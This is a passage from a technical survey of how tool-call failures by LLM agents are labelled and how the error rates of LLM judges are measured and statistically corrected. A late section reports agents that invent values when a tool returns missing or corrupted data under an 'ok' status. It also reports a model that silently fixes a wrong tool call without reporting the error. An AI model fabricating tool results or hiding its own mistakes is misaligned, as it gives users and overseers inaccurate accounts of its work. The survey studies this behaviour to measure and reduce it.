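Many label sets have no category for a fault in the tool. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. One of the label sets it covers, ToolScan, has seven types of error, all of them mistakes by the model: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and wrong argument names, values or types. A set for web services has four types: invocation, input, execution and interpretation. Execution is the closest to T-Eval's internal error. Albayaydh and colleagues concede that another team might have drawn the boundaries of the review's own categories somewhat differently.

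Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, use two sets. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. While preparing the tasks, human reviewers sorted models' failures into three categories:

- *Tool selection error*: the model chose an unsuitable tool or didn't use a necessary one.
- *Tool input error*: the model sent incorrect or incomplete arguments.
- *Interpretation error*: the model received the right data but misread or miscalculated it, or ignored a constraint.

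T-Eval's "input error" covers the first two categories, except cases where the model made no call. In the third category, the tool response would usually count as a success, because the mistake came after it.

For the published results, a judge used a separate list of 11 labels to diagnose about 6,900 failed runs. Four labels concern tool calls: a malformed call, the wrong tool, no tool use and failure to recover from an error. The other seven concern the model's reasoning and include stopping too early and inventing facts. The judge receives the whole run, the claims missing from the answer and a reference solution. It must choose one primary label, but it also lists contributing failures, marks those that caused others and gives a confidence level. The prompt includes rules for borderline cases. For example, the first bad argument counts as a malformed call, but repeating the same error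 without adapting counts as a failure to recover.

The servers were live and sometimes returned rate limits or temporary errors, yet none of the 11 labels is for tool faults. If an outage ruins a run, the nearest label is probably failure to recover, which counts against the model. That is defensible in a benchmark that compares models on the same servers, but a developer who used these labels to monitor a deployed system could blame the agent for an unreliable server.

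*COCOABENCH* has a similar gap. Its judge assigns codes from a list of nine, covering reasoning, tool use and vision. The code for getting stuck in a loop includes loops caused by a broken tool, on the grounds that the agent should have noticed. The judge's input also excludes screenshots and includes at most 600 characters of any other tool response, or 300 for a page's HTML.

Two examples in *COCOABENCH* also show how much a diagnosis can depend on the expected answer. In both, the same agent answers the same question about profit margins with May, at 26.0%. One example treats this as the correct answer to half of the question, so it classifies the failure as a format error. The other gives the correct answer as March, at 15.3%, and classifies the failure as a visual perception error.

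A missing category can also hide a failure that no agent caused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 25 runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One in which a content filter at the model's provider returned an HTTP 400. The experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attribute the failure to the coordinating agent in 4 of these runs and to another agent in 21.

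Wang and colleagues replace the list of labels with ten yes-or-no questions about each call. Two cover whether this was the right time to use a tool and the right tool to use. Four concern the arguments: whether they are complete, valid, correctly formatted and faithful to the context. The last four cover whether the response is informative, fits the tool's purpose, is correct for the given arguments and helps with the task. The judge also receives a flag showing whether the tool ran without a technical error, but is instructed to score the call independently of it.

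This format can record most of the overlaps described above. For the Portland forecast, the judge can record that the response is correct for the given argument but doesn't help with the task, and that the argument doesn't match the context. For the server crash, the judge can mark down both the date format and the response. A correct empty list can get full marks. If a tool's calls repeatedly get six yeses for use and input but four noes for the response, the problem is probably the tool itself. But the answers don't show which fault caused which.

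Adding up the answers loses much of this information. Two tools in the paper average 9.37 out of 10, though one has a success rate of 71.55% and the other 87.50%. Wang and colleagues checked the judgements for some of their tools by hand and found over 95% reliable, but they don't report how many they checked.

| Label set | What the judge or program labels | Labels per case | Fault in the tool |
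|---|---|---|---|
| T-Eval's REVIEW | One response | One of five | Internal error |
| Zheng and colleagues | One call | One symptom and one source | Runtime failure, in part |
| Bandi and colleagues, automated labels | A failed run | One primary label of 11, plus contributing ones | No label |
| *COCOABENCH* | A failed run | Any of nine, or "other" | No separate label |
| Wang and colleagues | One call | Ten yes-or-no answers | Good call, poor response |

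### One label, several labels or "unclear"

An agent can take only one next step, so a single label is convenient. It is also easy to compare with a gold label, and the shares of the different labels add up to 100%. However, the judge must discard any second fault, so it needs a rule for which one to keep. A common rule is to keep the earliest. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses this rule in its judge prompt because "the terminal error is only a symptom". *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) keeps more information by giving each of its 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that explains the outcome, and secondary labels for any other problems that the evidence independently supports.

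A single gold label can also lead developers to choose the wrong judge, because a judge loses a point when it picks a different but equally defensible label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined tasks in which an item can have several correct ratings. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. The study covered rating tasks in general, so the difference could be quite different for tool responses.

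Allowing several labels avoids discarding a real fault, but the judge may also add doubtful ones. *COCOABENCH* tells its judge to include a code even when it matches only partly, and to "err on the side of inclusion". It reports each code's share of all the codes assigned, which is easy to misread as a share of runs. If 100 runs all have a reasoning error and 40 of them also have a visual one, visual errors make up 29% of the codes but affect 40% of the runs. The 17% reported for tool and execution errors is also a share of codes, so the share of runs with such an error could be higher.

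*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also lets a judge leave a case contested, for example when two source systems have conflicting records of whether a parcel was shipped. People seem to need this option often. Zheng and colleagues asked trained annotators to check 140 of the study's records and let them answer "unclear". Only 86 records remained for comparing the annotators' error labels with the program's. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so unclear cases are probably less common in ordinary use.

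Language models may not use an option like "unclear" unless the prompt encourages it. *COCOABENCH* lets its judge write "other" when no code fits, which happened in fewer than 0.5% of runs. A prompt may still need both options, because "other" means that the list lacks the right label and "unclear" means that the evidence is insufficient.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) avoids some of the overlap by having annotators record separately where the failure occurred, which of the agent's abilities it involved, what happened, and who or what was mainly responsible. It separates these because a failed tool call may come from a bad argument, an unavailable service, or a malformed response that the agent failed to check.

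Two questions would probably be enough to label a single tool response. The first is whether the response achieved the goal (yes, no or unclear). If it didn't, the second is what to change: the arguments, the tool, only the time of the call, or unclear. The empty calendar gets a yes, and the crashed flight server gets a no with a change of arguments. When an answer is unclear for a harmless lookup, the agent can make one of the test calls described above. For a payment, a test call could charge the customer twice, so the agent should check the payment's status or ask a person.

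## How a label is scored, and what the judge's mistakes do to the counts

T-Eval gives a judge one point for each label that matches the gold label, so its score doesn't show which labels the judge confuses. Those errors appear in a *confusion matrix*, which has a row for each gold label and a column for each label the judge can choose. Each cell counts the responses with that pair of labels.

### One thousand labelled responses

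In this invented example, a person and a judge each labelled the same 1,000 tool responses. We assume for now that the person is always right. The example omits T-Eval's fifth label, "unable to accomplish", to keep the table small.

| Gold label | Judge: success | Judge: input | Judge: internal | Judge: irrelevant | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 873 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 900 | 97% |
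| Input error | 2 | 30 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 75% |
| Internal error | 2 | 4 | 34 | 0 | 40 | 85% |
| Irrelevant response | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Total | 889 | 43 | 49 | 19 | 1,000 | |
| Precision | 98% | 70% | 69% | 42% | | |

*Recall* is the share of a row that the judge got right. The judge found 30 of the 40 true input errors. *Precision* is the share of a column that the judge got right. The judge was right about 30 of the 43 responses it labelled as input errors.

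Each of four measures reduces the table to a single number. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of responses, $k$ the number of labels, $n_{ii}$ the number of correct answers for label $i$, $r_i$ the total of its row and $c_i$ the total of its column.

| Measure | Formula | This judge | Always "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ii}$ | 94.5% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{r_i}$ | 74% | 25% |
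| Macro-F1 | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{2n_{ii}}{r_i+c_i}$ | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$, with $p_e=\sum_i \frac{r_i c_i}{N^2}$ | 0.72 | 0 |

T-Eval uses accuracy as its score. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the labels' recalls, so the 20 irrelevant responses together count as much as the 900 successes. F1 combines the recall and precision of one label, and macro-F1 is the mean F1 over all labels. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$, which is the accuracy, with $p_e$, the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they do here. Here $p_e$ is 0.804, so most of the 94.5% agreement would be expected by chance.

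The judge is only 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "success". Its main weakness is irrelevant responses, of which it missed 12 out of 20. The resulting recall of 40% is a rough estimate, because with 20 cases the 95% margin of error is about 21 points either way.

Recall and precision can lead to opposite conclusions about the same judge. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had language models rate machine-written code comments. The judges flagged most of the comments that experts had rated incorrect, but the experts found many of the flagged comments at least acceptable. An agent sees only the judge's label, so precision determines how far it can rely on that label.

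### Rare errors

Merging the three failure labels into one makes the effect of rarity easier to see. The judge flagged 84 of the 100 failures as some kind of error, a recall of 84%. It also flagged 27 of the 900 successes, a false alarm rate of 3%. If $p$ is the share of responses that are errors, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false alarm rate, the precision of a flag is

$$\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}$$

The next table applies the same judge to traffic with different shares of errors.

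| True error rate | Flags that are right | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Error rate by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90.5% | 43.5% |
| 10% | 76% | 95.7% | 0.77 | 90.5% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 36% | 96.7% | 0.49 | 90.5% | 4.6% |

When 2% of responses are errors, almost two in three flags are false alarms, although the judge is no worse than before. As errors become rarer, accuracy rises but kappa falls. A developer who tests a judge on a set that is half errors, then runs it on a reliable service, should expect far more false alarms per real error than the test showed.

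A judge that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a judge that checked each step of a customer-support agent's runs. It flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false alarm rate reached 3.6%. If 5% of real runs had faults, only 55% of flags would be right at that rate, compared with all of them at a rate of zero. By the same method, it would take about 370 clean runs without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

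Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are. They also connect it to comparisons between systems. If two agents have different error rates, a judge with the same recall and false alarm rate for both will on average shrink the difference by the factor

$$J = R - F$$

This quantity is Youden's $J$, which with two labels is a rescaled balanced accuracy. For the judge above, $J$ is 0.81, so a true gap of 5 points between two agents appears as about 4. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy gave the judge that best ranked the systems in 75.2% of them, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

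Another problem is that kappa can be undefined for very reliable tools. If every response in a batch is a success and the judge labels them all correctly, the formula becomes 0/0. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports kappa as 0 in such cases, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the judge was guessing.

### Correcting a measured error rate

In the example, there were 100 errors, but the judge flagged 111 responses. Its 27 false alarms and 16 misses partly cancelled out, so a count can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked recommendations against a catalogue made 24 mistakes, but its total was off by only eight.

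When the judge's recall and false alarm rate are known, simple algebra can remove the remaining bias. Statisticians usually work with *specificity*, $S = 1-F$, the share of error-free responses that the judge leaves unflagged. The expected share of flagged responses, $q$, consists of the errors it catches and its false alarms:

$$q = pR + (1-p)(1-S)$$

Solving for the true error rate gives

$$p = \frac{q+S-1}{R+S-1}$$

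Here the formula gives $(0.111+0.97-1)/0.81 = 0.10$, the correct rate. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval. They also show that the uncorrected count is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. For this judge, the change happens at an error rate of about 16%.

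In practice, $R$ and $S$ are estimated from responses that a person has also labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge much like the invented one to decide whether points from different peer reviews were similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others, and the researchers used these rates to correct the judge's counts over 65,704 pairs. They had no human labels for pairs in which people had written both reviews, so they assumed the same rates applied there.

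If $m_1$ of the human-labelled responses are errors, $m_0$ are not, and the judge alone has labelled $n$ others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(R+S-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2S(1-S)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2R(1-R)}{m_1}\right]$$

Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term, since the other two depend on the human labels. The factor in front becomes very large when the judge is little better than guessing, because $R+S$ is then close to 1.

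The correction can also produce impossible error rates. If the invented judge flagged 2.5% of a week's responses, less than its false alarms alone would usually produce, the formula would give an error rate of −0.6%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three human-labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

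### Correcting several labels at once

The same idea works for a full set of labels. Divide each row of the confusion matrix by its total, so that $C_{ij}$ is the share of responses with true label $i$ that the judge gives label $j$. If $\mathbf{p}$ lists the true shares of the labels and $\mathbf{q}$ the shares in the judge's output, then

$$\mathbf{q} = C^{\top}\mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{p} = (C^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{q}$$

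Suppose a tool is updated and irrelevant responses rise from 2% to 6% of all responses, while successes fall from 90% to 86%. The invented judge labels most irrelevant responses as successes, so the measured share of irrelevant responses would rise only from 1.9% to 3.5%. If $C$ is known exactly, the matrix formula recovers the true 6%.

The formula fails if $C$ has no inverse, as when the judge treats two kinds of error identically. Its labels then contain no information about how many errors are of each kind. If the judge treats them almost identically, $C$ has an inverse, but small errors in $C$ cause large errors in the result.

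The more common problem is having too few examples of rare labels. A matrix for four labels has 12 independent entries to estimate, one for T-Eval's five labels has 20, and each row needs enough examples of its own. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with six ordered labels and estimated the matrix from 200 other items. For a label that truly applied to 250 of the 1,000 items, the correction brought the judge's average count from 312 down to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. They suggest merging rarely used labels before applying the correction. For tool responses, that might mean correcting only the overall error rate and treating the uncorrected split between error types as a rough indication.

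### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human labels. A person labels a random sample of the traffic and the judge labels everything. If the judge flags more responses in the full traffic than in the sample, the sample probably contained fewer errors than usual, and the method raises the estimate accordingly:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}}-q_{\text{sample}})$$

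Here $\bar{y}$ is the sample's error rate according to the person, and the two $q$ values are the judge's rates. The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1. A refinement, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with roughly 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and intervals as wide as the latter rule out little. The judges were poor at this task, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and the gap would be smaller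 for a judge like the one in the example.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the error rate changes. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 labelled responses were errors, but the true rate has since fallen to 2%. The judge now flags 4.6%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%, basic PPI gives 3.5%, and PPI++ gives 5.2%, which is worse than no correction. The two papers don't really contradict each other, since PPI's guarantee applies when the human-labelled sample comes from the same traffic as the rest. A developer who labels a fresh random sample each month can use PPI, while one who reuses old labels needs Rogan–Gladen.

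Reusing old labels is safe only if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, and they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3 ($J = 0.09$) than Qwen 2.5 ($J = 0.38$). Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with one shared set of human labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate labels for each model removed this false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

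The equivalent mistake with tool responses would be to measure a judge's error rates on a weather service and apply the resulting correction to a database that silently ignores filters, where the judge would probably miss many more errors. Fiedler advises reporting recall, specificity and $J$ separately for each system, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when $J$ is low or differs between systems. However, on maths questions $J$ was moderate for both models and did not differ significantly, and the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

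### How many human labels are needed

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, and his software refuses to report corrected results below 15. Those are minimums for valid statistics, and a precise error rate takes many more. The benefit of adding a judge with PPI++ can be expressed as an effective number of human labels:

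$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of responses that a person labelled, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the person's. For the invented judge, $\rho^2$ is about 0.60. If the judge labels 100,000 responses and a person labels 200 of them, the estimate is as precise as one from about 500 human labels alone. The table gives approximate 95% margins for a true error rate of 10%.

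| Method | 200 human labels | 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.4 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 points | ±1.2 points |

The judge reduces the number of labels a person must provide, but it doesn't replace the person. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that matching the precision of $n^*$ human labels still takes at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ human labels, however many responses the judge labels. With $\rho^2 = 0.70$, for example, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge labels match the precision of 200 human labels. More judge labels could reduce the 65, but not below 60.

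A weak judge may not be worth using. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge's labels below about 0.2. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a better judge. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when half the cases are errors and the judge's recall equals its specificity, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, though one judge passed on an easier benchmark.

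The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ. With a yes-or-no judge whose kappa was 0.81, a standard test on the raw labels could give a significant result about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on most items and still slightly favour one group, and with enough items that bias produces a statistically significant difference.

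The simplest safe choice of responses for the person to label is a random sample that the developer did not use to write or adjust the judge's prompt. But a random sample contains few errors, and the judge's misses are particularly hard to find. In the example, 16 of the 889 responses that the judge labelled "success" are misses, so a person who read 200 of those 889 would expect to find three or four.

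Labelling more of the doubtful cases is more efficient, as long as the analysis weights them correctly. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) had two judges grade 3,000 responses. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 on which the judges disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. Each sampled agreement represented about 11 agreements in the full set, so the analysis gave it about 11 times the weight of a disagreement. Kim recommends a similar approach when the judge is more reliable for some kinds of item than for others. With two groups of 500 items and $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and 0.3, the design that needs the fewest human labels to be as precise as 200 human labels alone uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A developer could likewise label more responses from the tools for which the judge is less reliable.

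### When the gold labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the person's labels as true. Suppose the person mislabels 3% of the errors and 3% of the successes at random. Of 1,000 responses with 100 true errors, the person would mark 124 as errors: 97 true errors and 27 successes. A flawless judge would flag exactly the 100 true errors. Scored against the person's labels, it would have an accuracy of 97% but a recall of only 78%, because the 27 mislabeled successes would count as errors it missed. The corrections would also estimate the rate at which this person marks errors, 12.4%, instead of the true error rate of 10%.

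The person's random slips make a good judge look worse, but if the person tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge looks better than it is. This can happen when the person sees the judge's answer, which the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed. The researchers tested for an effect and found close agreement between the two sets of labels, but they calculated that the test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

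The choice of labellers matters too. *ProactBench* (2026) used crowd workers and cautions that their ratings are not those of experts. For tool responses, someone who doesn't know the API may accept a plausible but wrong result as readily as the judge does. If two people labelled part of the sample independently, their disagreements would show where the definitions are unclear, although both could still share a misunderstanding.

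### Mistakes with different costs

Collot and colleagues give an example in which the better of two judges depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The judges labelled 1,000 items, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B was more accurate (90% against 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

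Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which follows from their aim of comparing violation rates between models. A avoids 16 misses but raises 64 extra false alarms, so for someone who acts on each label, it is the better judge only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy favours A because it implicitly treats a miss as about 11 times as bad, which is the number of non-violations per violation here.

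A developer can set the costs directly. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of responses with true label $i$ and judge's label $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the cost of that combination, the average cost per response is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,n_{ij}$$

Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1 because it leads to a needless retry, confusing two kinds of error has a penalty of 2, and accepting a failure as a success has a penalty of 10. The judge in the first table made 27, 12 and 16 of these mistakes, so the penalties add up to 27, 24 and 160. Missed failures make up about three quarters of the total, so the developer should work on those first, especially the 12 irrelevant responses. Retries are risky for a tool that takes payments, so the penalties could be reversed there.

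*A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses a weighted kappa, which penalizes a near miss on an ordered scale less than a verdict at the opposite end. T-Eval's labels have no natural order, so the standard weights don't suit them, and a developer would need to choose a penalty for each pair of labels.

### Answers that a program cannot read

A judge sometimes returns no usable label. It may write an essay, refuse, or stop mid-answer. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a program could read 94.2% of 52,500 judgements, but the smallest model's answers were unreadable 23% of the time. Katzy and colleagues also found answers in valid JSON with empty fields, which a check for valid JSON alone would miss. One model gave such answers in more than 80% of cases when the prompt was in Dutch and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

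Restricting the judge's output to a fixed format prevents most unreadable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable when it answered in free text. After the researchers had the API enforce a schema, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid.

A program can also misread a clear answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first results contained 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect" because the program had searched each answer for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". A search for "success" would also accept "unsuccessful", and a search for T-Eval's letter A could match the first word of "A connection error occurred". The researchers noticed the bug because the totals were impossible, which is a good reason to check the distribution of labels before calculating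 anything from it.

Studies differ in how they count answers that remain unreadable. *SLMJury* (2026) never counts them as correct, which lowers the judge's accuracy. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) treats them as missing and drops the item from every comparison that involves the affected setting. Dropping items can bias the results if the unreadable answers are not random. When a tool fails with a very long error log, for example, the judge may be more likely to give an unreadable answer, and dropping those items would make the measured error rate too low. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates refusals from malformed answers and also compares judges on only the items that all of them answered.

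Unreadable answers can affect the error rate. If 50 of a judge's 1,000 answers are unreadable and 105 of the rest flag an error, the judge's rate is 11.1% with the 50 left out. It would be 10.5% if none of those 50 responses were errors and 15.5% if all were. When the judge itself is scored, a "no label" column in the confusion matrix keeps these cases visible and counts them against recall. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) similarly reports how often a judge followed the required format and how often it gave a usable verdict in any format. If only the first rate is low, the judge needs a better parser or a stricter schema. If both are low, a different judge may be needed.

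## Experiments that plant a known error

Researchers can avoid the mistakes of human labellers by planting errors themselves. They take a correct tool call, or a whole run of correct calls, and change one thing, so they know in advance where the error is and what type it is. They can also run the judge on the unchanged version, where any error it flags is a false alarm.

### A calculator that returns wrong answers

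In 2024, Sun and colleagues generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave models a wrong result for each, supposedly from a calculator. They made the wrong results by replacing a digit of the right answer, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign.

When the models had to solve the problems themselves, wrong results in the prompt made them much less accurate. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems with its best prompt and no calculator, but only 23% when the prompt included a wrong result. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 90% to 76%.

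The researchers then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result. They added 300 correct results, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%. One version of the prompt gave no hint that the tool might be wrong. The others added a disclaimer that the tool sometimes makes mistakes, a disclaimer plus a confidence score, or a checklist covering the sign, the size of the number, the last digit and all the digits. In each table cell, the first number is the accuracy in percent without step-by-step reasoning and the second is the accuracy with it.

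| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 97 | 94 / 96 | 91 / 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 92 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 96 / 89 |
| Command-R+ | 83 / 73 | 89 / 78 | 87 / 81 | 77 / 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79 / 70 | 86 / 67 | 86 / 83 | 83 / 75 |
| Command-R | 62 / 59 | 64 / 68 | 67 / 80 | 60 / 71 |

The disclaimer raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, though with 600 results a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. The confidence scores are harder to interpret because they partly revealed the right answer. A calculator doesn't produce confidence scores, so the researchers computed them from how many characters separated the result from the right answer, which no real tool could do.

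In many of their mistakes, the models rejected a correct result. When they reasoned step by step, most of their mistakes were of this kind, usually because they had miscopied the problem. For example, a model that copies 9 × (20 + 7) as 9 × (20 + 1) will get 189 and reject the correct answer, 243. Warnings also led the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, to reject many correct results, whereas without a warning they mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

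Newer models that use tools for maths make a similar mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four such models on four datasets. For every model on every dataset, at least 15% of the errors arose because the model followed its own reasoning instead of a correct tool output.

The models' rejection rates rose with the number of characters that differed from the right answer, and followed the size of the numerical error much less closely. Changing 123 to 119 alters two characters but shifts the value by only 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and shifts the value by 246. Rejection rates dropped sharply for answers above a million. The larger models rejected most wrong results even on problems they couldn't solve themselves, which is encouraging for using a model to check a specialised tool.

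Sun and colleagues also tested more natural errors, made by the object detector and the movement planner of a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did worse on these errors, with F1 scores of 60 to 69 out of 100 under their best prompts. They often rejected the detector's output when its mistakes didn't affect the task, and even when it had made none. A judge that uses T-Eval's labels could fail in the same way, since a response with mistakes still counts as "success" if it achieves the goal.

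A disclaimer that helps a judge may not help an agent in the middle of a task. Kraishan's agents noticed 58.8% of plausible wrong values. Kraishan added a line to the prompts of two of them, telling them to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. These two detected 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may be less effective when the model is also carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had only one output to judge. This is a reason to label responses in a separate model call, although neither study compared the two arrangements.

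### Noticing an error and naming its type

The calculator test needed only a yes or no. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could name the type of error. The researchers started from correct multi-step runs in T-Eval and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, another tool-use benchmark. GPT-4o then rewrote the last call in each run to contain a mistake, using real mistakes by other models as examples. The researchers got the response to the faulty call from a stored copy, by running the call or, if they couldn't run it, by having GPT-4o imitate the tool. They checked the cases by hand and kept fewer than one in five.

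The model under test receives the run so far and has to take the next step. If it realises that the last call was wrong, it must correct the call and name one of four types:

- *Tool selection error*: the tool exists but is the wrong one.
- *Tool hallucination error*: no such tool exists.
- *Parameter key error*: the name of an argument is unknown, or a required argument is missing.
- *Parameter value error*: the content or format of an argument is wrong.

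All four are input errors under T-Eval. The test divides that label more finely than T-Eval does, and an agent could use the distinctions to decide whether to change the tool or the arguments. The test doesn't measure how often a model would mistake an input error for an internal error.

| Model | Detecting an error | Naming its type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 83.8 | 68.1 |
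| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9 | 44.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 62.9 |
| AgentLM-7B | 23.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-72B was the best of the 14 models at detecting errors but named the error type correctly in only about half of the faulty cases. GPT-4o detected somewhat fewer errors but was the best at naming their type. A developer who needs to know the type of error, and not just that one occurred, could easily choose the wrong model by looking only at detection scores.

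The naming score covers only faulty calls, while the detection score also includes error-free calls, for which a model gets a point by not reporting an error. The gap between the columns is therefore not simply the share of errors that a model noticed but misnamed. For example, AgentLM-7B almost never reported an error when there was one, yet it scored 23 on detection, nearly all of it from error-free calls.

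The type of error made a very large difference. Huang and colleagues give each model one "reflect" score per type, without separating detection from naming:

| Planted error | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 23.4 | 10.2 | 36.9 |
| Nonexistent tool | 97.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Wrong argument name | 79.7 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| Wrong argument value | 86.2 | 94.1 | 97.0 |

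A call to the wrong tool with valid arguments usually returns a normal-looking response. The other mistakes tend to produce an error message, which can reveal the correct label. In the paper's example of a wrong argument name, the tool returns an error saying that `content` is an invalid parameter key, and the correct label is "parameters key error". A high score in such cases mostly shows that the model can read the error message.

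*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on explicit signals. The researchers forced agents to call tools that always returned unusable data. When the response had the status "error", the agents never made up a value. When the status was "ok" but the data were missing, stale or corrupted, they made up a value in up to 45.3% of cases. After comparing several defensive prompts, the researchers concluded that the agents did this because they lacked a named failure state, not because they deferred to the tool. If that is right, a list of failure labels could help an agent simply by giving it something to report other than a value.

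CRITICTOOL's low scores for recognising wrong-tool errors probably understate how often the models detected them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 for recognising these errors but 56 for correcting them, so it often switched to the right tool without reporting a mistake. Huang and colleagues call this "correction without reflection". Under the prompt, the model's main task is to continue the run, and it has to report an error only if it detects one. A judge that must label every response can't skip the report.

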